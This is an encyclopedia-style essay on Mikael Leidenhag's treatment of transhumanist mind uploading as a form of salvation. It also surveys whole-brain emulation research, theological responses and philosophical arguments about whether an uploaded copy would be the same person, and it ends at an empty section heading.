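# Mikael Leidenhag on mind uploading and technological immortality

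## Leidenhag's work and the proposal he examines

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Its advocates hope that a person who no longer depended on a body could live for as long as someone maintained the hardware and files. The idea comes from transhumanism, a movement that seeks to use science and technology to radically enhance human capacities and overcome ageing and death. Mikael Leidenhag, a philosopher of religion, argues in *Saved through technology* (2020), an article in *Religion Compass*, that transhumanism itself produces beliefs about salvation and the final destiny of the world.

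Leidenhag received his doctorate in the philosophy of religion from Uppsala University in 2016. According to his biography at the University of St Andrews, he then held postdoctoral fellowships at Edinburgh (2017–2019) and Queen's University Belfast (2019–2020), and came to St Andrews in 2020 to set up the *St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology*, which he still helps to edit. In 2024 he also joined the Queen's Foundation, a theological college in Birmingham, as a research associate who develops grant projects. He studies the relationship between theology and science, and has published on religious naturalism, transhumanism and whether evolution leaves room for purpose.

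Most of his longer work deals with religious naturalism, the view that nature is the only or main source of religious meaning. In his Uppsala thesis, *Naturalizing God*, he argued that a strict naturalism, on which everything reduces to one kind of physical stuff, cannot account for agency, for how thoughts are about things, or for why words have right and wrong uses. He thought a looser naturalism that admits several kinds of property does better but seems to invite dualism, the division of the world into mind and matter. He also rejects the popular compromise that consciousness emerges from complex matter and then acts back upon it. He explains in his encyclopaedia article *Christianity and Religious Naturalism* that an emergent property with its own causal powers would need something nonphysical to hold them, which a naturalist cannot allow. He prefers panpsychism, the thesis that mind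 pervades the universe down to its most basic level. In *Naturalizing God?*, his book on the same theme, Leidenhag (2021) again concludes that panpsychism is the most promising framework for religious naturalists.

These arguments are about nature and God and do not commit him to a view about computers. They also make him easy to confuse with Joanna Leidenhag, a theologian at Leeds with whom he has written on emergence. Her book *Minding Creation* (2021) defends a theological panpsychism.

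His more recent publications are on other subjects. RelBib, a German bibliography of religious studies, lists five newest titles under his name, on topics such as explanation in science and religion and purpose in nature, and none mentions transhumanism. Both *Can there be an apophatic science-engaged theology?* (2024) and Leidenhag's *Considering the Place of Apophaticism within Science-Engaged Theology* concern apophatic theology, the tradition that holds that human beings cannot fully comprehend God. His 2020 article is still his main text on transhumanism.

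### From a scan to a person

Transhumanists, as Leidenhag describes them, believe that humans are at an early stage of their development, and they want to use modern science to raise our physical, intellectual, psychological and moral capacities far above their present level. Some of them hope for technological immortality, which means using technology to survive without a fixed limit. One route would be a treatment that stopped ageing. Another would be uploading, which, unlike that treatment, would leave the body behind.

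Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the usual definition in *Aspects of Mind Uploading* (2021). He describes uploading as a hypothetical technology that transfers human minds to computer hardware through whole-brain emulation. A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how it works. It must simulate a particular brain because a simulation of a typical one, though it might be useful to neuroscientists, would not help a person who hopes to survive her own death.

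To illustrate how uploading might work, Weber (2023), in *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?*, asks readers to imagine a scanner that could observe how each neuron communicates with the others, and a computer simulation built from that record. His sketch, together with the conclusion advocates draw from it, has four steps.

The first is to scan the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of data that an emulation needs. One is the brain's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, down to the individual synapses (the junctions at which one neuron acts on another) and possibly the molecules found there. The other is a recording of the brain's activity. Hospital methods such as fMRI and EEG cover the whole brain but are far too coarse to pick out individual neurons or single electrical pulses. Researchers currently produce complete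 wiring diagrams by imaging extremely thin layers of dead tissue with electron microscopes, so they cannot go back and record the same brain's activity.

Next, somebody has to turn the scan into a model, that is, into equations a computer can solve. A common and very simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces each neuron to one changing quantity, the voltage V across its membrane:

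τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how fast the neuron responds. Without input, V leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest. With enough input, V reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. V then drops back, and each downstream neuron receives an input proportional to the strength of the connecting synapse. The wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but it does not directly give the synapse strengths, the thresholds or τ. These depend on molecular details, and a modeller who lacks those details must assume the values, often the same ones for every neuron.

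The third step is to run the model, with the computer repeatedly updating all the voltages in tiny increments of time. To produce behaviour, engineers also need a real or simulated body, so that signals from the senses reach the neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the movement changes what the senses pick up next.

Then comes the step of treating the result as the person. Family, courts and banks would have to accept the running program as the woman who lay down in the scanner, and she herself would have to expect, beforehand, to wake up as that program. No engineering takes place at this point. Those who take the step make a judgement, and it depends on three assumptions:

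1. The model captures everything in the brain that matters to the person's mind.
2. Running the model produces a mind.
3. That mind is the original person.

Each of these can fail separately. If the model omits something important, such as the chemistry that sustains a person's moods, running it might still produce a mind, but a different mind from hers. Even a perfect model might produce no experience when run, just as a perfect simulation of a storm doesn't make the computer wet. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, will find this harder to believe than their opponents will. And even if a mind with her memories and turns of phrase does appear, it may be a new person who exactly resembles her. The worry grows because a computer could run the same file twice. Häggström also treats the question of whether uploads would be conscious separately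 from whether uploading preserves personal identity.

The three assumptions also call for different kinds of evidence. Neuroscientists can at least partly test the first, about capture, by comparing what a model does with what the brain does. Such a comparison could not show that the model has experiences, or that it is the same individual as the brain it came from, because a mindless imitation or a new person with the old memories would pass the same tests.

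### What researchers have emulated so far

The technical discussion still builds on *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It followed a 2007 workshop there, where experts from several fields met to work out the challenges and necessary milestones. Sandberg and Bostrom presented emulation as the ultimate goal of computational neuroscience and as a testing ground for brain research. They expected copyable brains to have a large economic effect. As possible benefits for the individual, they mentioned backup copies and "digital immortality", provided that someone deals with the ethical problems and the problem of identity.

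They also thought emulation looked achievable, based on extrapolation from existing technology, but found artificial intelligence harder to foresee. That comparison has held up poorly. The prediction about emulation has done better, though so far only at the scale of an insect.

Seventeen years after the roadmap, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviewed the field in three areas: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and emulation together with embodiment. It focused on five organisms that neuroscientists commonly study. The most publicised results since then all concern the fruit fly.

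In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a simulated fly moving in a physics engine, software that computes how bodies move and collide. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model contains 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, with wiring taken from a real fly's brain, and each neuron follows the integrate-and-fire rule. The simulated fly walked, turned, and groomed one antenna after the other. Nexithon Technologies put the accuracy of its behaviour at 91 per cent, but that score does not measure how closely the simulated neurons follow the activity of neurons in a living fly.

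The Eon fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing the strengths of its synapses, which is largely how animals learn. Neuroscientists call this capacity plasticity. Its absence is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to live on in a computer, because a person uploaded in the same way would keep whatever memories her wiring had preserved but never form new ones.

A larger map followed in September. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented the brain and central nervous system of an adult male fly, which Google and the HHMI Janelia research campus had mapped with partners. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, reports about 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs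 and wings. Anyone who models the brain alone has to find another way to connect it to the legs. Google and Janelia released a wiring diagram, so somebody still has to add equations and run them to simulate the fly's nervous system.

Within weeks, programmers had connected versions of the fly's network to Minecraft, a robot and a simulated Bitcoin trader, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the network could play Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote of these projects overall that "we have not uploaded flies". He examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The network that seemed to play Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, had trained too heavily on a single track. It did not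 work on other tracks and made little use of visual input.

Mineault was writing about the autumn's demonstrations, so his criticisms do not automatically apply to Eon's model. Taken at face value, the Eon fly gives some support to the assumption about capture, since a wiring diagram and a crude rule for each neuron were enough to produce recognisable walking and grooming. But every healthy fly walks and grooms, so these behaviours cannot show whether a scan preserves what one particular animal has learned, which is largely the kind of thing a person would want to preserve. The model is also far smaller than a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many.

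Mineault adds that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Even a functionalist could agree that the present models lack consciousness because they leave out too much of what a fly's brain does, and still expect a better emulation to have a mind.

### What the 2020 article sets out to do

Leidenhag's article appeared online in September 2020 and in the November issue of *Religion Compass*. This account relies on its abstract and keywords. In the abstract, he promises an overview of transhumanism, including its historical roots and some of its internal debates, and of how theologians have responded to its ambitions and predictions. He holds that whether Christianity and transhumanism are in conflict or can manage a "cautious friendship" depends on how one understands salvation. He ends by claiming that transhumanism gives rise to its own soteriology (an account of what people need saving from,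 and how) and eschatology (an account of the final destiny of persons and the world).

Mind uploading is one of the paper's keywords, along with "soteriology" and "singularity". The singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes too rapid to foresee. Leidenhag asks what sort of hope transhumanists are offering, and a hope can resemble a religious one whether or not the technology could ever fulfil it. The abstract does not argue about whether an uploaded copy would be the same person or whether a computer could have a mind, questions that other philosophers take up.

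## Technological immortality as a form of salvation

In most Christian soteriologies, God saves people from sin and death through Jesus Christ, and the saved share in God's life. In traditional Christian eschatology, the dead will rise, God will judge them, and a new creation will follow.

In *Saved through technology*, Leidenhag ties the choice between conflict and "cautious friendship" to how one understands salvation. He also makes a separate claim that transhumanists have their own soteriology and eschatology, which a Christian could accept while remaining on friendly terms with them.

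### Rescue from death and restored relation to God

Leidenhag's abstract does not apply the claim about conflict and friendship to uploading, but two common ideas of salvation suggest how it might apply. If salvation means above all rescue from death, uploading and resurrection would meet the same need, and their advocates could easily become competitors. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who promotes technological immortality, predicted in 2007 that it would largely put religions out of business. But a Christian with this view of salvation might also regard uploading as an extreme form of medicine, and Christians have run hospitals for centuries without thinking they were competing with God. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon notes in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024) that Michael Baggot, a professor of bioethics in Rome, rejects the hope of digital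 immortality yet welcomes technology that lengthens life.

Other Christians think of salvation first as the repair of a broken relationship with God, through forgiveness and a changed life. Uploading would not repair it. If uploading preserved a woman who had cheated her brother, ten thousand more years of life would not by themselves reconcile her to him or to God. On this view, uploading threatens salvation no more than a pacemaker does, unless people expect from it what they ought to expect from God. The Vatican's International Theological Commission discusses transhumanism at length in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), and Mares (2026) reports the Commission's warning that people who place total trust in technology risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God".

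Leidenhag seems to be right that the idea of salvation makes a difference, but either idea can lead to conflict or friendship, depending on what people want uploading to do for them.

A journal of science and Christian faith published both readings in June 2020, a few months before Leidenhag's article appeared. Winyard (2020), in *Transhumanism*, finds the transhumanist view of God, human existence and salvation markedly different from the biblical one, and objects that transhumanists would overturn moral and physical boundaries that God has set. Mercer (2020), in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, thinks Christianity is flexible enough to include people altered by technology, and perhaps beings created by artificial intelligence. He cites as a precedent the apostle Paul's successful argument that Gentiles could follow Christ without first becoming Jews. The comparison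 is suggestive, though nobody in that dispute doubted that the Gentiles were human beings.

Menacho and Puig-Puig (2025), in *In Tech We Trust?*, compare transhumanist and Christian salvation more systematically. They point to the desire for immortality that drives transhumanism, the difference between a salvation that people achieve and one that they receive, and the collective nature of Christian salvation.

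A serious argument supports the contrast between conquering and receiving. If salvation consists in a loving relationship with God, no procedure could produce it, not even uploading that worked perfectly, because nobody can compel love. But this does not show that uploading is wrong, or even unwise. Friendship is also something people receive, and nobody thinks that using a telephone shows disrespect for it.

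The contrast between individual and collective salvation has more bearing on uploading as a practical scheme. Menacho and Puig-Puig grant that transhumanists want the whole population to benefit, but maintain that each person's salvation is still an individual project. Christians also have hope for the dead, including those who died young or under oppression, whereas scanning cannot help people whose brains have decayed. Some transhumanists have wider hopes. Russian transhumanists have adopted the ideas of Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who wanted science to raise all the dead, but whole-brain emulation offers no way to do this.

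Developing the technology may also harm people who never benefit from it. Mørch (2026), in *Når vi forbindes med kunstig intelligens, bliver alting godt*, a theological study in Danish of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, raises this problem about scanning, since researchers would have to slice up many brains before they got useful results. Mørch invokes Kant's rule that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. The objection is strong against scanning the living, but much weaker if the brains come from dead donors who had consented.

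### The body and the realm of information

Several critics compare transhumanists to the Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements who typically saw the body as a prison and secret knowledge as the way out. *"Magnifica humanitas" and the risk of the digital age*, the Society of African Missions' summary of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, puts his remarks on the wish to transcend human limits under the heading "The New Gnosis of transhumanism". Mørch cites the philosopher Mark C. Taylor, who calls the singularity "Techno-Gnosticism". Some advocates of uploading have described the body in similar terms. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who popularised the idea in the 1980s, identified himself with a process going on in his head and body, and called the rest "mere jelly".

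Some theologians extend the comparison by arguing that people who expect to survive as a file treat information as what is most real about a person and the body as a replaceable container. On this view, the digital world takes the place of heaven, since it is where the person escapes decay. Most transhumanists would object that they do not believe in anything supernatural, and they have a point, because a stored mind would still depend on physical hardware. It would not be supernatural in the sense used by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas either. For him, the supernatural is what human beings cannot reach by their natural powers without God's grace, whereas engineers would have achieved digital survival through those powers alone.

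Treating information as central to what a person is also does not commit anyone to leaving the body. Aquinas held that the soul is the form of the body, meaning that it makes the body's matter a living human being. The philosopher Luciano Floridi is sceptical of transhumanism even though he thinks that persons consist of information. The theological objection therefore applies to the further belief that information about a person can be separated from her body and still be her.

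Technologists have given theologians other reasons to take the body seriously. Researchers in embodied cognition, the study of how the body shapes thought, have found that robots process information better when they can move and sense their surroundings. Human language also draws on bodily experience. We speak of a warm welcome because affection often comes with physical warmth, and we say that prices climb because the level in a glass rises as we fill it. An uploaded person might keep these expressions, much as people who lose their hearing late in life tend to keep their speech. But she might slowly lose touch with the bodily experiences that gave them meaning, and prayers and rituals are full of such language.

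Kurzweil accepts that an uploaded mind would need a body, and imagines a virtual one. So theologians may find it more useful to ask how worship and belief would change in a very different body. They cannot object to radical bodily change as such, since Christians expect it at the resurrection.

### Kurzweil's account of the end

Transhumanism has a practical side, concerned with drugs, implants and longer healthy lives, and a more visionary side, centred on the hope of digital immortality. Leidenhag's claim that transhumanists have their own soteriology and eschatology fits the visionary side much better, because someone can want a drug for memory loss without having any view about the fate of the universe.

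Kurzweil has such a view. As Mørch explains it, he divides cosmic history into six epochs. Matter first forms atoms and molecules, followed by DNA, brains, and information technology, which is the current epoch. In the fifth, humans merge with artificial intelligence. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 and expects people to overcome their biological limits, with uploading as part of the change. In the sixth, intelligence spreads until all matter and energy serve computation and the universe "wakes up", a result Kurzweil is willing to call God.

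This is plainly an eschatology, and it contains a soteriology in which technology rescues people from their biology. Mørch goes further and calls it a substitute religion. He takes four reasons from the theologian Michael Burdett, who notes that transhumanists envision victory over death, promise transcendence, expect technology to transform and glorify human beings, and offer hope of a better future. Mørch adds Martin Luther's definition of a god as that from which one expects everything good. By that definition, artificial intelligence appears to be Kurzweil's god, but the definition is very broad. Luther meant it to include people who put their trust in money, few of whom would say they had joined a religion.

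A post in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, takes the opposite side. It argues that biblical religion is fundamentally about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects things of people, and that most transhumanists believe in no such God. On this view, the likeness between transhumanism and religion is superficial. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, suggests why the likeness exists. He argues that people have wanted to transform human life radically since ancient times, but before the Enlightenment they expressed this wish only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practice. If Hughes is right, transhumanists may share old desires with believers without having a religion themselves. This counts against the phrase "substitute religion" but not against Leidenhag's claim, because someone can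 have beliefs about salvation and final destiny without believing in a creator.

Mørch's main theological objections concern Kurzweil's views of the future and God. He uses the theologian Jürgen Moltmann's distinction between *futurum*, a future that can only grow out of what the present already contains, and *adventus*, a future in which something new arrives from outside. Kurzweil allows only *futurum*, whereas Christians believe the resurrection of Jesus shows that God can intervene from outside. Kurzweil's God can also exist only once the right conditions arise, so it depends on the universe, might never exist, and could not rescue anyone from outside. These objections explain well why a Christian cannot adopt Kurzweil's scheme, but they give little guidance to a reader who does not already believe that God intervenes.

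None of this shows that uploading would fail, since people told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane. Mørch also offers criticism that does bear on whether Kurzweil's predictions deserve belief. Kurzweil relies on a "law of accelerating returns", according to which information technology improves exponentially. By his figures, a thousand dollars bought 0.00001 calculations per second in 1939 and about 100 billion by 2023, an increase by a factor of 10¹⁶, or one doubling roughly every nineteen months.

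Kurzweil's specific forecasts have been less accurate. He was roughly right that by 2009 most purchases of books, music and films would involve no physical object. But he also expected people to have largely left the battlefield by then, and computers to have disappeared into walls, furniture, clothes and bodies by 2019. Mørch adds that growth which looks exponential may later level off. Even if the growth continues, cheap computation alone would not show that anyone can transfer a mind.

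### Living indefinitely and being unable to die

Kurzweil also promises less than immortality in the strict sense, which means being unable to die. He wants people to live as long as they wish, and, as Mørch reports, he expects backups to make death very unlikely because destroying every copy of a person "may be close to impossible".

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Suppose that in any year there is a fixed chance *p* of losing every copy of a person. Her chance of surviving *n* years is then

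(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* may be. Her expected lifespan is about 1/*p* years. If three copies sit in different places, each has a one per cent chance of destruction per year, and somebody replaces lost copies annually, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million. She can expect to live about a million years, but her chance of reaching ten million is only about one in 22,000.

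To have any chance of living for ever, she needs the yearly risk of death to fall fast enough that the risks for all future years add up to a finite number. In theory, adding one copy every year would achieve this if accidents were independent and storage never stopped growing. But accidents are often not independent, and a war, a software fault or a company's bankruptcy could destroy all the copies at once. Even with ever more copies, she could still die, though she would have some chance of never doing so. The calculation also assumes that a surviving copy would be her.

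If salvation means a final rescue from death, uploading does not offer it and so does not rival Christianity in this respect. It only postpones death, as medicine does, though perhaps for much longer. The eternal life Christians hope for is also meant to be a different kind of life, shared with God and sustained by God rather than by backup copies.

### The religious transhumanist reply

Cannon, who has led the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thinks that critics attack only part of the movement. Cannon complains that Baggot almost completely ignores religious transhumanists, but agrees with him that many secular transhumanists practise a religion without recognising it. This second point, made from inside the movement, is close to what Leidenhag claims.

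Cannon's own view rests on theosis, the Christian doctrine that human beings can and should become like God. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026) he says transhumanism is as old as that doctrine and describes resurrection as a natural possibility on which technological and spiritual development may converge. He also denies that uploading requires contempt for the body. He argues that all minds have bodies, and that a mind that moved to a more robust body would still be embodied, so the move would resemble resurrection. For the same reason, he rejects the general claim that minds are independent of any substrate, the material that supports them.

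He also responds to the contrast between conquering salvation and receiving it. In *From Atheism to Religious Transhumanism* (2024), he writes that Mormon transhumanists use all the means, "technological and otherwise", that God's grace extends to them. On this view, a believer could receive an upload with the same gratitude as a successful operation.

This shows that a transhumanist need not put technology in God's place. But Cannon can reconcile the two so easily partly because he understands God and grace differently from many Christians. He holds that God is natural, and he declines to condemn Pelagianism, the teaching that people can become good without special help from God, which most churches regard as a heresy. A Christian who believes in a God beyond nature, and in a salvation that human effort cannot bring about, can accept Cannon's respect for the body and still reject his account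 of resurrection.

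## Whether an uploaded copy would be the same person

A backup protects a woman from death only if the person who wakes up from it is her, rather than someone exactly like her. Everyday English uses "the same" for both. Two sisters can own the same dress because each bought one or because they share one. Philosophers call the second kind of sameness numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even if his friends didn't notice.

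Many advocates of uploading hold the pattern view, on which a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past a rock, which lasts even though the water is always new. Our bodies also replace most of their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this kills us. The psychological-continuity theory is related but more cautious. It says that a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later person's memories, intentions and character derive from the earlier person's through the right chain of causes.

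Suppose, for now, that a running emulation would be conscious.

### One scan and two copies

Suppose a technician scans Ruth's brain without harming it, and computers in Oslo and Lima then each run an emulation of her. Both emulations remember lying down in the scanner and ask to speak to her husband, while Ruth goes on with her day. Could she also be either of the emulations?

1. If Ruth is identical to the Oslo emulation and also to the Lima emulation, then the two emulations are identical to each other. (If *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*, then *y* = *z*.)
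2. They are not identical to each other, since somebody could switch off one and leave the other running.
3. So Ruth is not identical to both.
4. Nothing favours one over the other, because both came from the same scan by the same procedure.
5. So Ruth is identical to neither.
6. The computer in Lima has no effect on the one in Oslo. If Ruth is not the Oslo emulation when both are running, she would not be the Oslo emulation if it were the only one.
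7. So Ruth would not survive as an emulation even if the technician made just one.

The philosopher Eric Olson makes an argument of this kind in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*. His "central dogma" is the claim that technology could literally transfer a person from a human organism to a computer. He borrows the phrase from molecular biology and does not mean it as an insult.

Defenders of uploading usually object to the sixth step. They say that a person survives as long as her psychological continuity does not branch, so Ruth would be the Oslo emulation if nobody had started the one in Lima. Olson finds this arbitrary because it makes her survival in Oslo depend on an event in another country that does nothing to the Oslo computer. The rule also has the alarming implication that a harmless scan has ended the life of Ruth at lunch, since she and an emulation both continue her psychology.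 Olson adds that, for all anyone knows, Martians could be scanning him in this way in mid-sentence.

A more plausible rule is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. On this rule, Ruth is the woman at lunch, who has her body as well as her memories. But the Oslo emulation would have been Ruth if the scan had destroyed her brain and nobody had run a second copy. Olson asks why bodily continuity should count for so much here, in a theory that allows people to survive without it. Chalmers states the difficulty as an argument for pessimism: if the emulation is not the person while the biological original is alive, destroying the original should not turn it into that person. He does not fully accept the argument and leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before letting anyone upload him destructively.

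Olson gives another example that involves only one computer at a time. Suppose two societies each own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British want to question a replica, because they think the man himself has suffered enough. The Austrians want the real Wittgenstein, to attract tourists. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so it is hard to see how one could get the man and the other a replica.

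### Patterns and material things

Olson thinks these puzzles arise because we are material things, and a material thing can replace its matter bit by bit but not all at once. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, for example. If Ruth is an organism, or even just a brain, she stays where she is when the information is transferred.

A defender of the pattern view could say that Ruth is literally a pattern and not a material thing. She could then be in Oslo and Lima at once, as *Moby-Dick* is in many libraries, and the copying argument would fail at its second step because the two computers would contain only one person. Olson replies that patterns of this kind never change. Chairs can move from a square arrangement into a circle, but the square arrangement does not become circular. Ruth does change, since she falls asleep and wakes up. The emulations will change too, and if the one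 in Oslo learns Norwegian and the other does not, this view implies that a single person both knows Norwegian and does not know it.

Mark Walker accepts part of this in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He distinguishes a type, such as a novel, from a token, such as one printed volume, and grants that uploading saves only the type. He thinks saving the type may be worth losing the token. This is a coherent thing to want, and an author might want it for her book. But when Ruth fears death, she fears the loss of the token, which uploading would not prevent.

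The philosopher David Lewis offered a different solution, in which a person is a series of stages over time. On this view, two people already existed before the scan and shared their early stages, as two roads may share a bridge. This is consistent with the logic of identity, but it implies that nobody can tell how many people now share a single body.

### Parfit and Weir's dilemma

Derek Parfit responded to branching by denying that identity is what matters in survival. He begins *The Unimportance of Identity* with a machine that destroys his body on Earth and sends its exact description to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. People disagree about whether he would wake up there or die. Parfit thought that once we know how the later person's body and psychology relate to his, there is no further fact to disagree about. He held that psychological continuity and connectedness,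 which he called relation R, are what matter. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person and two later people. Ruth would stand in this relation to both emulations, so on Parfit's view she would lose nothing important by having two successors, even if she were identical to neither. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, argues that Parfit's reasoning does not defeat its target, the view that what matters is being identical with someone who is alive later, but develops a version of the argument that does.

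In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Ralph Weir (2024) uses Parfit to raise a problem for uploading. On the intuitive view of personal identity, whether a future person is the same as someone alive now is a deep, all-or-nothing fact over and above body and psychology, and seems to require something like an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, identity is nothing more than certain continuities, which come in degrees. Transhumanists usually appeal to the revisionary view to explain how someone could become an upload, but when they explain why that person should want to, they appeal to the fear of death and the hope of enjoying the future oneself. If Parfit is right, such concern makes sense only on the intuitive view.

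If defenders of uploading keep the revisionary view, they must explain why Ruth should care so much about surviving. If they adopt the intuitive view, they must explain why the person in the computer would be her, and they can no longer say it is her because the computer preserves her psychology.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa replies to the first horn of the dilemma that someone who loves cubes, and then learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces, should start to value solids with six square faces. In the same way, Ruth should start to value whatever her identity turns out to be. Weir answers with the example of a collector who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then discovers that it is ordinary violet quartz. The collector may reasonably value it less.

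Weir's example better fits someone who had believed in a soul. Still, a transhumanist can reply that sleep doesn't preserve anything deeper than continuity either, so uploading would be no worse than going to bed. Weir points out that she would then have to stop calling death an immense tragedy. He also argues that people who value continuity should prefer modest enhancements. That is a reason against turning Ruth into a superintelligence, but hardly one against a faithful emulation, which would change her psychology very little.

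Olson imagines that kidnappers will scan him harmlessly, start an emulation, and then torture either the emulation or the man with his body. If continuity were all that mattered, he should not care which one they torture. But he would much rather they chose the emulation, even though he assumes it would suffer just as much. Most people would probably share his preference, though Olson admits he may be wrong about his own interests.

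The second horn of the dilemma is hard to avoid because nobody can detect where a soul has gone. On the intuitive view, the physical and psychological facts do not determine who is who. Weir notes that some transhumanists expect a superintelligent machine to settle the matter, but it would only have more of those facts.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Gradual replacement might avoid this problem. Chalmers describes tiny robots that each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then take its place, until the whole brain is artificial. As Weir reports Chalmers's argument, Ruth would survive the replacement of one per cent of her brain, since otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing us. The same is true of each further one per cent, until her whole brain has been replaced. Her stream of consciousness would continue, and her family would still treat her as Ruth. If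 she can survive the slow procedure, she should also survive a faster one, and eventually an instantaneous one.

Weir thinks he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not a hundred per cent. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits do the neurons' work, but whether that is enough to preserve a person is the point in dispute. Her family's confidence also proves little, because they would be just as confident that a perfect impostor was her.

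Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends gradual replacement but not sudden replacement. A tree can remain the same tree while it grows new cells over many years, but replacing every cell in an instant would produce a new tree. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene object that no particular speed could separate survival from death. Weber answers that speed is only a sign of something more basic, which philosophers call immanent causation. This means that a thing that lasts helps cause its own later states. The earlier brain does much to produce the later one during gradual replacement, but little or nothing during sudden replacement or copying.

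If Weber is right, the copying argument fails for gradual replacement. Suppose robots spend three years replacing Ruth's neurons, and a technician also starts an emulation from a scan. The woman with the artificial brain has a better claim to be Ruth than the emulation does, so there is no tie. But this would not give her technological immortality. Researchers now map brains by slicing dead tissue, which leads towards the kind of uploading that Weber thinks nobody survives. Even after a successful replacement, her backups would still be copies. If her hardware failed and somebody restarted her from a backup, the result would be in the same position as the Oslo emulation.

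### What other people decide

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that this debate neglects other people. They think personal identity is in large part a social construct. Being a particular person means having certain relationships, rights and duties, which depend on what people collectively accept, just as being Prime Minister does. Someone's own sense of who they are also depends on others, who store some of their memories and remind them of what they have forgotten. The paper gives the examples of two men with severe amnesia: Scott Bolzan, who resumed his old identity with great help from the people around him, and Benjaman Kyle, who had to build a new one because he had nobody to tell him who he was.

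Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. After one dies, Tibetan Buddhists search for a child they accept as his reincarnation, and teachers then raise the child in that role. When there are several candidates, a ceremony with balls of dough can decide between them. Bamford and Danaher do not claim that reincarnation occurs, but they infer that an upload's success would depend on whether she and her community believed in it. They expect belief to come more easily if the change is gradual, the new body resembles the old one, and there is no long gap.

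A ceremony of that kind could settle which emulation gets Ruth's house, but it is much harder to believe that it could settle whose pain she should dread before the scan. The authors disagree about whether there is any truth about identity beyond people's beliefs about it. One holds that there is not. The other thinks this view may leave something out, since a hermit who has spent a whole life alone would presumably still be someone.

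### Leidenhag on persons and bodies

Leidenhag has written about what a person is, though not in connection with uploading. *Christian Materialism and the Quest for Human Personhood* (Leidenhag, 2017) examines the work of the American philosopher Kevin Corcoran, a Christian who thinks human beings are wholly material. In *A New Way to Be Human*, Corcoran recalls looking into his father's casket at age four while his mother told him his father was with God. Corcoran cannot bring himself to share her belief in an immaterial soul.

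Corcoran holds that a body constitutes a person without being identical to her, as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. Melting the statue destroys it but leaves the bronze. Similarly, a human body could stay alive after losing all capacity for beliefs and desires, but the person would no longer exist.

Leidenhag agrees that a person is more than a body, but doubts that a materialist can consistently say so. The mind's dependence on the body does not explain how matter produces a first-person perspective. He argues that if matter does not necessitate mental properties, they must be basic features of the world, which is closer to panpsychism than to materialism. He also thinks that if physical causes fully explain what a person's body does, the person's intentions play no part in causing it.

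He then defends forms of dualism that take the body seriously. In Charles Taliaferro's version, a healthy person is a functional unity of mind and body, and Leidenhag remarks that when he kisses his wife "it is not simply a soul kissing her". In William Hasker's version, the brain's workings give rise to the mind as a new individual substance. Leidenhag thinks such views can also explain why sights, smells and pains belong to a single subject. He does not claim to have proved dualism, and says his criticisms are equally compatible with panpsychism, the view he prefers elsewhere.

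Leidenhag draws no conclusion about uploading, but some seem to follow. If Ruth's body constitutes her without being identical to her, as Corcoran holds, perhaps a computer could constitute her later. Leidenhag rejects Corcoran's view, and so gives up one possible way to upload her. Olson considers this approach and finds that it doesn't help with copying, because two computers could then constitute her at once. On Hasker's view, a computer that gave rise to a mind would most naturally give rise to a new one, even if that mind had Ruth's memories. Panpsychism leaves the matter open, because it is a view about how widely mind is spread and doesn't settle which later mind would be hers.

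### Copying and the resurrection

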